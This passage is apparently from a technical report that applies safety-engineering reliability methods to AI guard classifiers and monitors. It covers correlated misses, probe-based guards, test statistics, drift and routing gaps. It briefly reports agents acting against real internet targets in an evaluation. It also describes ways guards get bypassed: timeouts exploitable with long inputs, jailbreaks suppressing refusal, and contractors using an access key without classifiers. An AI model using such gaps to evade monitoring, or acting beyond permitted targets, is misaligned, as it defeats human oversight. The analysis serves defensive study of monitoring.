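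Models also judge similar models leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking was between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. The researchers say they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar without making it worse. Kim and colleagues found a plausible mechanism, in which a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

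It's harder to say whether shared web data causes models to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping data, similar feedback training and similar architecture as explanations but doesn't test them. Some of that correlation would appear even between forecasters with nothing in common, because an unexpected event surprises them all. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) finds a mean correlation of 0.937 between the ways four model families deviate when they describe writing systems. It attributes this to the web text they all learn from, but the models probably have more in common than that.

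In the experiment with 150 models, by contrast, changing the dataset mattered little. However, its datasets are collections of text filtered and mixed in particular ways, so two of them may contain much of the same material. The experiment shows that changing the filtering and mixing adds little independence, but it doesn't show what effect a truly separate body of text would have.

### The same serving system

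Serving software formats the text, loads the weights and routes each request to a model. A fault at this level affected Yang's study of judges, described earlier. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the service used Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field recording which model had replied. A similar substitution could leave a company guarding a model with a copy of itself, and the company might find out only from its logs.

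*Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) reports 17 faults found by repeating a medical fine-tuning job on a second, separately built set of software. Four were found only because the second set used a different language runtime, the software that executes programs in a given language. The fault with the largest effect on the trained model was in how the software turned the data into text. These were training faults, but a guard and a guarded model that use the same formatting code at run time could receive the same garbled input.

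Faults of this kind are the easiest common causes on the list to deal with, because an inspector can find them by tracing components and a second server or formatting library can remove them.

### Anthropic's production guard

The guard that Cunningham and colleagues describe for Anthropic's Claude models involves several kinds of sharing. It looks for conversations that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe on the guarded model's activations screens all traffic. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with an external classifier, a separate language model fine-tuned for the job.

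| Kind of sharing | Anthropic's system |
|---|---|
| Weights | The probe reads the guarded model's activations |
| Base model | In earlier versions, classifiers fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 guarded the larger Claude Opus 4, so they shared a family |
| Training data | Synthetic examples for the classifiers, written to follow a constitution |
| Policy | The constitution determines what the classifiers count as harmful |
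| Vendor | Anthropic built both the guard and the model |

The first *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (2025) explains that synthetic data lets Anthropic respond to a new threat by editing the constitution and generating a new training set, which would take far longer with human-written examples. But the guard then depends on what the constitution covers, what the generating model can write, and what it refuses to write.

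By the strict wording of IEC 61511, this guard is not independent of the model, though it appears to work well. It flagged 0.05 per cent of production traffic and used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. These results describe the whole system under attack, so they don't measure how many of the guarded model's own failures the guard would miss.

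An earlier comparison in the same paper suggests that what a classifier can see can matter more than how many classifiers there are. Anthropic replaced a pair of classifiers, one reading prompts and the other replies, with a single classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the pair and 2 in 226,000 against the single classifier. At the pair's rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could be due to chance.

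### When closeness is worth the dependence

A guard that reads the guarded model's activations can use evidence that exists only there. If a user sends a request in a private code, the text may be meaningless to an outside guard, but the model has to decode it before it can answer, and a probe can read the decoded meaning from the activations. A probe also needs almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations, so a company can run it on every message.

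A probe can catch a harmful request that refusal training missed if the model represented the harm but complied anyway. If the model did not represent the harm, as with the softly worded requests, the probe has no signal to detect. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* summarises earlier research which found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and that many jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the harm signal stays high. The coding agent that recognises its own bad patch in a fresh conversation is a similar case.

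A classifier that reads a model's activations can still detect the wrong thing. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) tested a probe on an AI agent that, in some runs, read material containing planted malicious instructions. The probe flagged all 141 runs in which the agent took an unsafe action, each time before the action. It also flagged all 99 runs in which the agent saw the instructions and behaved safely, and 18 of 40 runs with no planted instructions. Used as an automatic block, it would have stopped 117 of the 139 safe runs (84 per cent). The probe had learned to detect that the agent had seen an attack. After the researchers retrained it only on runs with planted instructions, the same activations helped to separate safe runs from unsafe ones.

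The joint miss formula shows how much dependence a close guard can afford. Dividing it by the guarded model's failure rate p1 gives the guard's conditional miss rate:

conditional miss rate = p2 + ρ·√(p2(1−p2)(1−p1)/p1)

Here p2 is the guard's overall miss rate, and ρ is the correlation between its misses and the model's failures. The table assumes the model fails on 1 per cent of harmful requests.

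| Guard | Overall miss rate | ρ | Conditional miss rate | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 2% | 0 | 2% | 50 |
| Close | 2% | 0.06 | 10% | 10 |
| Close | 2% | 0.2 | 30% | 3.3 |
| Outside | 10% | 0 | 10% | 10 |
| Outside | 10% | 0.1 | 40% | 2.5 |

The close guard misses a fifth as many cases overall as the outside guard, but a correlation of only 0.06 cancels that advantage if the outside guard is fully independent. The outside guard rarely is, though, and at a correlation of 0.1 it does worse than the close guard at 0.2. Choosing between them therefore requires measuring the correlation of each.

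The measurement would test a probe, a guard built on the same base model, a guard from another vendor and a set of written rules on the same collection of the guarded model's confirmed failures, with all four set to the same false alarm rate. The tester would record which failures each one misses and which pairs miss the same failures. Researchers could adapt the 150-model design to find out how much each kind of sharing reduces independence. They would train guards from the guarded model's own base, from a second run on the same data and from a run on different data, give them all identical guard training, and compare their conditional miss rates.

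### How designers add separation

*Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, an entry in a catalogue of machine-learning engineering practices, advises that a checker should share no code, weights or runtime dependencies with the model it checks. It suggests using fixed rules, constraint checkers or a smaller model trained to spot anomalies. Following this advice would remove the common causes of failure that an inspector can trace. But the advice doesn't cover shared training data or a shared policy, so a smaller model trained on the same examples could comply and still miss the same cases.

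Using a different mechanism has the best evidence as a way to gain independence. Yang's rule layer overlapped far less with language-model judges than the judges did with each other, at least on familiar kinds of action. Designers should check that the mechanisms differ. For example, Goel and colleagues mention unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers proposed it as a complement to refusal training, but later work found that the two behave much alike.

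Different training data can also help if it targets the shared weakness. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, further training taught Qwen3Guard to give a request the same verdict however bluntly it was worded. The guard's miss rate on requests that the guarded model answered fell from 76 to 11 per cent, and it also improved on unfamiliar test sets. Its architecture and vendor stayed the same. To choose such data, the guard's developer would need to know what the two models had in common.

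Using a different team or vendor is easy to arrange but gives the least assurance, given how little the company name explained on Helm. A customer choosing between vendors could screen candidates by their outputs. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compress two models' answers to the same open-ended prompt, first separately and then joined. The more the joined text shrinks, the more patterns the answers share. If the answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 190 joined, the distance between them is (190 − 100) / 120 = 0.75. If they compress to 140 joined, it is 0.33.

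They took all 703 pairs of 38 models, corrected for how often each character appears, and compared the distances with shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. The relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.216 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning) but had the same direction on every benchmark. A test like this can help a buyer rule out an obviously similar guard before running the harder test on the guarded model's own failures.

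## How low a miss rate can testing demonstrate?

Suppose a company collects 29 harmful requests that its model wrongly answered, and its guard catches every one. A mediocre guard could do that by luck. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) gives the probability that a program fails at least once in n inputs as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that it fails on each input. The probability of no failures is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ. A guard that misses 10 per cent of such requests would catch all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. Because a guard that misses 10 per cent or more would pass the test less than one time in 20, the company may claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 10 per cent.

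### How many demands a claim takes

For any other miss rate, the tester sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Rounded up, this gives 29 demands for a miss rate of 0.1, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. For a small miss rate p, the number is close to 3/p.

If the guard misses k of the n demands, the upper limit of the exact binomial interval is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of 5 per cent. A spreadsheet can calculate it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The table gives how many demands are needed to bring the limit below each target.

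| Misses in the test | To show a miss rate below 0.1 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 5 | 103 | 1,049 | 10,511 |

A guard that misses 5 of 100 demands has a measured miss rate of 5 per cent, which suggests a risk reduction factor of 20. But the upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 10.2 per cent, so the test does not quite demonstrate a factor of 10.

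Small tests also fail good guards. A guard with a true miss rate of 5 per cent has only a 23 per cent chance of getting through 29 demands without a miss, so its owner will be tempted to repeat the test. But over 15 attempts, even a guard that misses 10 per cent of demands has about an even chance of at least one clean run. The tester therefore has to fix the number of demands in advance and report every attempt.

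Only the guarded model's own failures count as demands. If the model fails on 1 per cent of harmful requests, a tester needs about 29,900 requests to find 299 demands and about 300,000 to find 2,995.

### Why 300 test cases may be worth 30

The calculation assumes that each demand is drawn independently from the cases the guard will meet in use. Test sets rarely satisfy this assumption, because collecting new harmful cases takes more work than rewording existing ones. A tester might write 30 requests and have a language model reword each one ten times. If the guard recognises the first version of a request, it will probably recognise the other nine.

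Survey statisticians correct for this with the same kind of formula that converts a panel of judges into effective votes. With m versions of each request and a correlation of ρ between the results for two versions, n cases are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation between versions | Independent cases that the 300 are worth | Miss rate that a clean run rules out |
|---|---|---|
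| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | 47 | 6.2% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The tester cannot estimate ρ from a run with no misses, because there are none to check for clustering. Without other evidence, the safe count is 30, the number of original requests.

Video frames are just as closely related, as the stopped vehicle example showed, so ten minutes of film contains only one demand if a worker enters the robot cell once. Repeated runs of one task don't add much variety either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute ran a single challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real targets on the live internet. Those runs give a fair estimate of how often this happens on that challenge, but they are weak evidence of how agents would behave on a different one.

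The bias from having one team write all the cases is harder to correct for, because no formula accounts for the kinds of harm nobody on the team thought of. Five people may write a thousand different cases that all reflect the same idea of what a dangerous request looks like. Yang's rule layer, for example, missed 6 per cent of familiar actions and 53 per cent of held-out ones. Testing it on more familiar actions would only have narrowed the interval around 6 per cent.

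Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the software will meet in operation, because the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. They know of no way to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. Representative testing is especially hard for a guard that faces attackers, because they choose whichever inputs they find to work. If a guard misses none of 299 randomly chosen requests, the result supports a miss rate below 1 per cent for requests drawn the same way, but it doesn't support any particular rate for someone searching for a request the guard will miss.

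### Wrong labels

Someone also has to decide which test cases are harmful. In software engineering, the test oracle is whatever judges a program's output. For a classifier, the oracle is a set of labels written by people or by another model. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the oracle and the test equipment now limit what engineers can claim.

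Harmless test cases mislabelled as harmful limit how low a miss rate a test can demonstrate. Suppose 2 per cent of the cases marked harmful are really harmless. A perfect classifier would let them through, and the test would count each as a miss. Its measured miss rate would be 2 per cent however many cases the tester added, so the test could not demonstrate a risk reduction factor above 50. An expert can correct this with fairly little work by rechecking only the apparent misses.

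Labellers can also make the opposite mistake and mark harmful cases as harmless. This mistake is harder to find, and it can make the measured miss rate too low. Suppose labellers mark 970 of 1,000 harmful cases as harmful and 30 as harmless. A classifier trained on labels from the same people has probably learned the same mistake. If it misses 10 of the 970 and all 30 of the others, the measured miss rate is 1 per cent but the true rate is 4 per cent. Finding the 30 means checking the cases that both the labellers and the classifier judged harmless, and a realistic sample may contain hundreds of thousands of those.

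Re-examining only the apparent misses can therefore make the estimate worse, because it corrects labelling errors that raise the measured miss rate but not those that lower it. Dropping the cases that labellers disagree on, as Yang did, has a similar effect.

The lowest miss rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the hazard. A second camera can settle whether a person stood in a robot cell, but experts may disagree about whether an answer about chemistry gave real help to a poisoner. If they disagree on 3 cases in 100, testing against their labels cannot demonstrate a miss rate of 1 per cent.

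### The rest of the probability of failure on demand

A classifier can only catch what reaches it while it is running. Let u be the share of demands that arrive while the classifier is out of service, r the share that nobody routes to it, t the share on which it takes too long and the system lets the case through, m the miss rate, and a the share of detected cases in which the block itself fails. The layer works only if all five go right, so

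PFD = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − r)(1 − t)(1 − m)(1 − a)

With a 5 per cent miss rate and 1 per cent unavailability, the PFD is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595, and the risk reduction factor falls from 20 to 17. The table adds the other terms one at a time, with illustrative values.

| Added failure | Share | PFD so far | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier misses the case | 5% | 0.050 | 20 |
| Classifier out of service | 1% | 0.060 | 17 |
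| Case never routed to it | 2% | 0.078 | 13 |
| Time-out lets the case through | 1% | 0.088 | 11 |
| Block fails | 1% | 0.097 | 10 |

A far better classifier would add little protection in this system. If it missed one case in 1,000, the PFD would still be 0.05 and the risk reduction factor 20. Unavailability of 1 per cent, or 88 hours a year, alone limits the factor to 100.

Bridges and colleagues argue that a layer's boundary includes hardware and software bypasses. They say the standards for safety instrumented systems count only the instruments, so a system calculated to be SIL 3 can actually be SIL 1. The committee that set the relief valve's PFD at 0.1 would accept a better figure if, among other options, an independent audit proved that crews leave an isolation valve closed less than 0.5 per cent of the time. By the formula for clean runs, proving this would take 598 inspections with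 no closed valve.

Routing deserves the same scrutiny, because large services often can't run their best classifier on everything. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its slower Safety Reasoner assesses. If the small classifier misses 4 per cent of harmful cases and the reasoner misses 5 per cent of those it receives, the pair misses 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05, or 8.8 per cent. A test of the reasoner alone would measure only the 5 per cent. OpenAI also sometimes runs the reasoner asynchronously to avoid delaying the user, and intervenes afterwards if it finds unsafe content. That can stop a long conversation, but a verdict that arrives after the harmful answer counts as a time-out in the formula.

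Anthropic allows some users to access models whose output its classifiers do not restrict. An analyst should treat these users as a separate scenario in which the classifier's PFD is 1, because averaging them with other users would hide that the classifier provides no protection in their case.

An outage need not let any requests through. OpenAI (2023) reported on its status page that a faulty configuration of its safety classifier made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 unavailable for about 25 minutes in May 2023. If a system refuses every request while its classifier is not responding, u and t don't contribute to the PFD, but customers lose service. If the system lets requests through, the share of time-outs in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to t, because an attacker who discovers that very long inputs make the classifier time out will send long inputs.

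### Eleven months without a filter

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, and many of the outside vendors that vetted them had weak screening.

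The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic was never reviewed. For harmful requests through those platforms, the classifier's probability of failure on demand (PFD) was 1. No benchmark would have revealed this, because the classifier itself had not changed.

Anthropic then ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent in the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have served both harmless and harmful ends. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. This is reassuring about the number of demands on the layer in those months,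 but it does not make the layer any better, and the search relied on another model with its own miss rate.

The company also concluded that similar gaps unknown to it were now more likely. Its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was open, had not considered the contractor platforms. In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained an access key that let them use the powerful Mythos Preview model for about two weeks without the blocking biological classifiers.

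To estimate r or u, an analyst can send known harmful test requests through every live route and count how many the system blocks. These checks are easy to repeat, but a wrongly set flag stays wrong until someone notices, so a thousand checks in one afternoon provide little more evidence than one.

### False alarms and the temptation to switch off

The choice of threshold, which trades misses against false alarms, also affects how low a miss rate a test can demonstrate. Suppose 298 of 299 harmful test cases score above 0.7 and one well-disguised case scores 0.2. A threshold just under 0.2 catches all 299 and demonstrates a miss rate below 1 per cent. A threshold of 0.7 misses one, which raises the upper limit on the miss rate to 1.6 per cent. If the low threshold flags 5 per cent of harmless requests and the high one flags 0.1 per cent, a service with a million harmless requests a day would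 have 50,000 false alarms at the low threshold and 1,000 at the high one. Most owners would choose the high threshold, and the one missed case would then limit the risk reduction they could claim to a factor of 63.

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier with a miss rate of 5 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, or about one real case in every 106 flags. Reviewers learn to expect false alarms, and the quickest ways to reduce their workload are to raise the threshold, approve flags without reading them, or exempt the users who complain most.

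Littlewood and Strigini make a related point about alarm systems, whose effect on overall risk depends on the balance of false and missed alarms, the design of the display and the training of the operators. Exemptions can cancel the benefit of a strict threshold. Suppose a strict threshold misses 3 per cent of harmful cases but annoys so many teams that 10 per cent of demands come through exempted accounts. The PFD is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.127. A looser threshold that misses 10 per cent and provokes no exemptions has a PFD of 0.10. With these miss rates, the stricter threshold gives less protection once exempted accounts carry more than about 7 per cent of demands.

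There is little documentation of how often operators loosen or bypass learned classifiers for this reason, and The Next Web does not explain why Anthropic's internal flag existed. Still, a test report that gives a miss rate without the false alarm rate at the same threshold omits information needed to judge whether operators will keep that threshold.

### Rates too low to test

For software on which lives depend, such as flight controls, Butler and Finelli use a target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

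Testing still takes too long when programmers fix faults as they find them. In one experiment they cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. Extrapolating the trend, they calculate that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Reaching a mean time to failure of 289 units took 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, while reaching 1,054 units took 74,364.

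Littlewood and Strigini also give the chance that a program that has run for a time t₀ without failure will survive a further time t. For an observer with no prior opinion of the program, it is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An engineer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must either observe a billion such hours first or begin with a strong belief that the program is that reliable.

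Past success with the same method supports only a weak belief of that kind. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, their formula gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed next time. A supplier whose last ten guards all met their targets would have an 11 in 12 chance of success with the next one, or about an 8 per cent chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes that the new guard resembles the old ones, and they know of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

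These limits don't rule out the ordinary credits in LOPA. Demonstrating a risk reduction factor of 10 takes 29 demands without a failure, and a factor of 100 takes 299, while the two papers discuss failure rates many orders of magnitude lower. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to being credited with a fixed limit such as a PFD of 10⁻⁴. That figure came from guidance for the British nuclear industry, which barred analysts from assuming a better PFD for safety-critical software. They argue that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect.

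Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and can be tested much faster than real time, which seems to suit classifiers. A system that takes one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to test could demonstrate their one-in-a-billion target in 16 days. A classifier can likewise score 2,995 cases in minutes, or the 29,956 needed to demonstrate a risk reduction factor of 10,000. But the tester also needs that many independent demands with correct labels, and a system around the classifier that fails less often than the claim allows.

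| Credit | Clean demands needed | Largest combined share of demands that label errors, outages, unrouted traffic and failed blocks may affect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 10%, less the miss rate |
| 100 | 299 | 1%, less the miss rate |
| 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.1%, less the miss rate |
| 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.01%, less the miss rate |

The argument against testing therefore applies to learned classifiers at much lower reliability levels than to flight software. A careful company can demonstrate a risk reduction factor of 10. A factor of 100, where SIL 2 begins, requires labels and operations to be right more than 99 per cent of the time. At 1,000 or more, almost any labelling dispute or misrouted service defeats the claim. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recommends probabilistic testing most strongly at SIL 4, although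 another part of the standard accepts that very high reliability is extremely difficult to show that way. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

The factors demonstrated for two guards in series can be multiplied only if the guards fail independently. If each catches 29 demands out of 29, each has a demonstrated factor of 10, and multiplying gives 100 after only 58 tests. But 29 demands are far too few to test independence. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would rate a three-program system hundreds of times safer than it is. To demonstrate a factor of 100 for two guards without assuming independence, a tester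 has to run both on the same 299 demands and find none that gets past both.

Testing again cannot feasibly demonstrate the required miss rate when demand is constant. To stay within the SIL 1 limit for high-demand functions, the guard that received 2,000 harmful requests a day could miss only about one in 8 million. Demonstrating that rate would take about 25 million harmful requests without a miss, which is 34 years of the service's traffic.

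## How long does a measured miss rate stay valid?

A test result holds only for demands drawn from the same mix as the test. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as a sum over every kind of demand:

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here P(x) is the share of demands that are of kind x, and F(x) is 1 if the software fails on x and 0 if it does not. F depends on the software and P on its users, so two companies can run identical software and have different PFDs. Zhao takes an example from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), where GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another. If a user sent nine questions like those in the first set for every one like those in the second, GPT-4o would fail 12.7 per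 cent of the time. With the proportions reversed, it would fail 41.2 per cent.

Yang's rule layer had a miss rate of 6.1 per cent on familiar actions and 52.9 per cent on unfamiliar ones. If a share s of demands is unfamiliar, the overall miss rate is 0.061 + 0.468s, which exceeds 0.1 once s is above about 8 per cent. A company that started using its agents on cloud services could therefore lose the layer's credit for a tenfold risk reduction, even if the rules stayed the same.

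A guard's demand profile also depends on the model it guards, because only requests that the model answers are demands. If the developer switches to a model that refuses more, and the extra refusals are all of requests the guard used to catch, the guard's miss rate rises because it misses the same number of requests out of fewer demands.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests a day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
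| Requests the model answers (demands) | 100 | 20 |
| Demands the guard misses | 10 | 10 |
| Guard's PFD | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The same 10 harmful answers a day still get through, but the guard's risk reduction factor has fallen from 10 to 2. An analyst who updates the demand rate but keeps the old PFD will predict 2 harmful answers a day instead of 10.

### Why a test resets a valve and not a classifier

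A shutdown valve works when it is installed, and the chance that it has seized grows with time. Its average PFD is therefore λτ/2, where λ is the rate of hidden faults and τ is the time between tests. A test reveals whether the valve has seized, a crew repairs it if so, and the PFD returns to nearly zero.

A classifier has no mechanical parts that can seize. With the same weights and settings, it will score a stored message next year much as it does today, so rerunning the old test set will give about the same miss rate no matter how much users have changed. The rerun is still worth doing because it can reveal a corrupted file or a substituted model, like the one that answered some of Yang's requests.

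Engineers have a similar problem with partial tests. They may move a shutdown valve part of the way, which shows that it is not stuck without stopping the plant, but does not show that it seals when fully closed. If a partial test finds a share c of faults and engineers run it at intervals τ₁, with a full test at longer intervals τ₂, the average PFD is

cλτ₁/2 + (1 − c)λτ₂/2

With λ = 0.02 a year, c = 0.7, a partial test every year and a full one every five years, this gives 0.007 + 0.015 = 0.022, about twice the 0.01 from a full test every year. For a classifier, the old test set is a partial test that covers software faults but not changes in demand. The full test needs newly collected and labelled demands. If nobody runs one, τ₂ is the whole life of the service.

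### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose a guard's miss rate is 0.04 on the day of its test and rises by 0.01 a month. It reaches 0.1 at six months and 0.16 at twelve, and the average over the year is 0.10. In general, for a starting miss rate p₀ and a monthly rise d,

average miss rate = p₀ + dτ/2

The second term has the same form as λτ/2. The first term has no equivalent in the valve's formula, because a classifier misses some cases even when new. The table assumes that retraining always brings the miss rate back to 0.04.

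| Months between retrainings | Average miss rate | Highest miss rate | Factor from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 14 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 24 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 6 |

The guard in the third row barely reaches a factor of 10 on average, and it performs worse than that in the second half of every year. The average also assumes a steady rate of demands. If demands rise evenly and triple over the year, more of them arrive when the guard is at its worst, and its miss rate for the year is 0.11.

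Plant operators can take λ from failure records for many similar valves. The guard's owner has no such records for d and has to estimate it from fresh samples. With 100 new demands a month, expected misses rise from 4 to 5 in the first month, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the sixth month they reach 10, which is hard to overlook, but by then the guard has already reached the limit.

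The number of flags can fall because the guard is missing more harmful cases. With 100 demands a month, a guard whose miss rate rises from 0.04 to 0.16 flags 84 harmful cases instead of 96. Managers may wrongly conclude that harmful use has fallen.

### Measured declines

Splitting data randomly into training and test sets can hide drift, because the classifier trains on examples from the same months it is tested on. A time-based split trains on earlier data and tests on later data. *SEROA* (2026) compares the two methods for three classifiers that identify the service behind encrypted network traffic. All three scored above 90 per cent with a random split and about 75 per cent with a time-based one. These scores are macro-F1, which combines misses and false alarms and averages over the classes, so they can't be converted to miss rates.

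According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), biases of this kind invalidate a large fraction of published results on detecting attacks, and a dataset collected at one moment cannot show drift however a researcher splits it. Most datasets have no time axis, but *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) follows a classifier of forum questions for 52 weeks. A version trained once at the start gradually got worse, while one retrained every quarter on all the data so far stayed much steadier.

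None of these classifiers is used for protection, and the evidence on guards is less direct. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests ten guard models. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 85.3 per cent of the full test set but on only 33.8 per cent of new prompts that did not come from public datasets. This comparison tests unfamiliar prompts rather than later ones, and the guard may have seen some of the public prompts in training. A buyer who relied on the 85.3 per cent figure would still have greatly overestimated the guard's accuracy on unfamiliar requests.

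Two studies of content moderation do use dates, but their results need careful reading. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, trained a small classifier on earlier reader comments and tested it on 6,500 from 2017. The number of toxic comments it missed rose from about 65 to 77 per 1,000 comments, toxic or not. Part of that rise may come from a larger share of toxic comments in the later sample, because the classifier missed 15.5 per cent of the toxic comments from 2017, barely above the 15 per cent ceiling the researchers had aimed for on the earlier data. Their general measure of change in the text was 0.08, far below its alarm level of 0.30, although the share of comments attacking people's identity had risen by 3 percentage points.

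The decline was much larger when they moved a classifier to another dataset, which contains hate speech that its collectors chose to be hard for classifiers. The miss rate was 28.9 per cent, yet the general measure, at 0.28, stayed under its alarm level. An update on 800 selected examples cut the miss rate to 14.8 per cent. But the accuracy figures imply that false alarms on harmless comments rose from about 63 to 71 per cent, so few services could have used the classifier before or after the update. The monitor that tracked misses directly raised an alarm in both experiments, but it needs correct labels, which a live service usually gets late.

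Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 language models on 3,000 dated Reddit posts. GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for posts from 2017 to 0.60 for posts from 2022, and most other models declined too. F1 falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if a model's error rates stay the same, so the decline may not be drift. One small model found no hateful posts in any year, and its scores on harmless posts imply that the hateful share of the sample fell from about half to three-tenths. If those shares are right, GPT-4o missed about 19 per cent of hateful posts in both years, while its false alarm rate rose from about 31 to 36 per cent. The published scores therefore show no loss of protection for this model, though the calculation is approximate.

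Another experiment in the same study isolates changes in language better. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word of the same meaning. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9 per cent of the sentences, and six of the 20 models changed theirs on more than 10 per cent. The study also found slightly negative correlations, between −0.15 and −0.28, between model rankings on each of four undated benchmarks and rankings on the dated posts. The intervals all include zero, so a high benchmark rank gave no useful indication of how well a model would do over the years.

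### When drift comes in steps

New kinds of harmful request tend to appear suddenly, so a straight line is only a convenient model of drift. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that the Chinese company Sangfor sells to businesses. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, so the paper is partly a developer's account of its own product. In the two months after Sangfor introduced a new update process in April 2026, the team handled 15 new threat scenarios, about one every four days. Some were familiar requests disguised in new ways, and others were kinds of harm absent from the training data, such as help with gambling.

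Until someone updates the guard, its PFD for a new scenario may be close to 1, regardless of its average PFD. Sangfor's manual update process took from a few days to a couple of weeks per threat. Its automated process takes 16 to 24 hours after staff confirm the threat, and it handled 14 of the 15 scenarios without engineers taking over.

Noticing a new kind of harm can take longer than updating the guard to catch it. The system looks for unnamed kinds of harm by grouping conversations unlike anything in the training data, and it reports a group once it contains at least 30. If a service receives three conversations of a new kind a day, the system takes ten days to report them. If a new scenario appears every four days, and each takes ten days to notice and one day to fix, the guard would have almost three uncovered scenarios on average.

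### Demands that look for the gap

LOPA assumes that demands occur independently of the safeguard's weak points. A seized relief valve, for example, does not cause the pressure in a vessel to rise. But people who want a harmful answer may try one request after another and keep whichever works.

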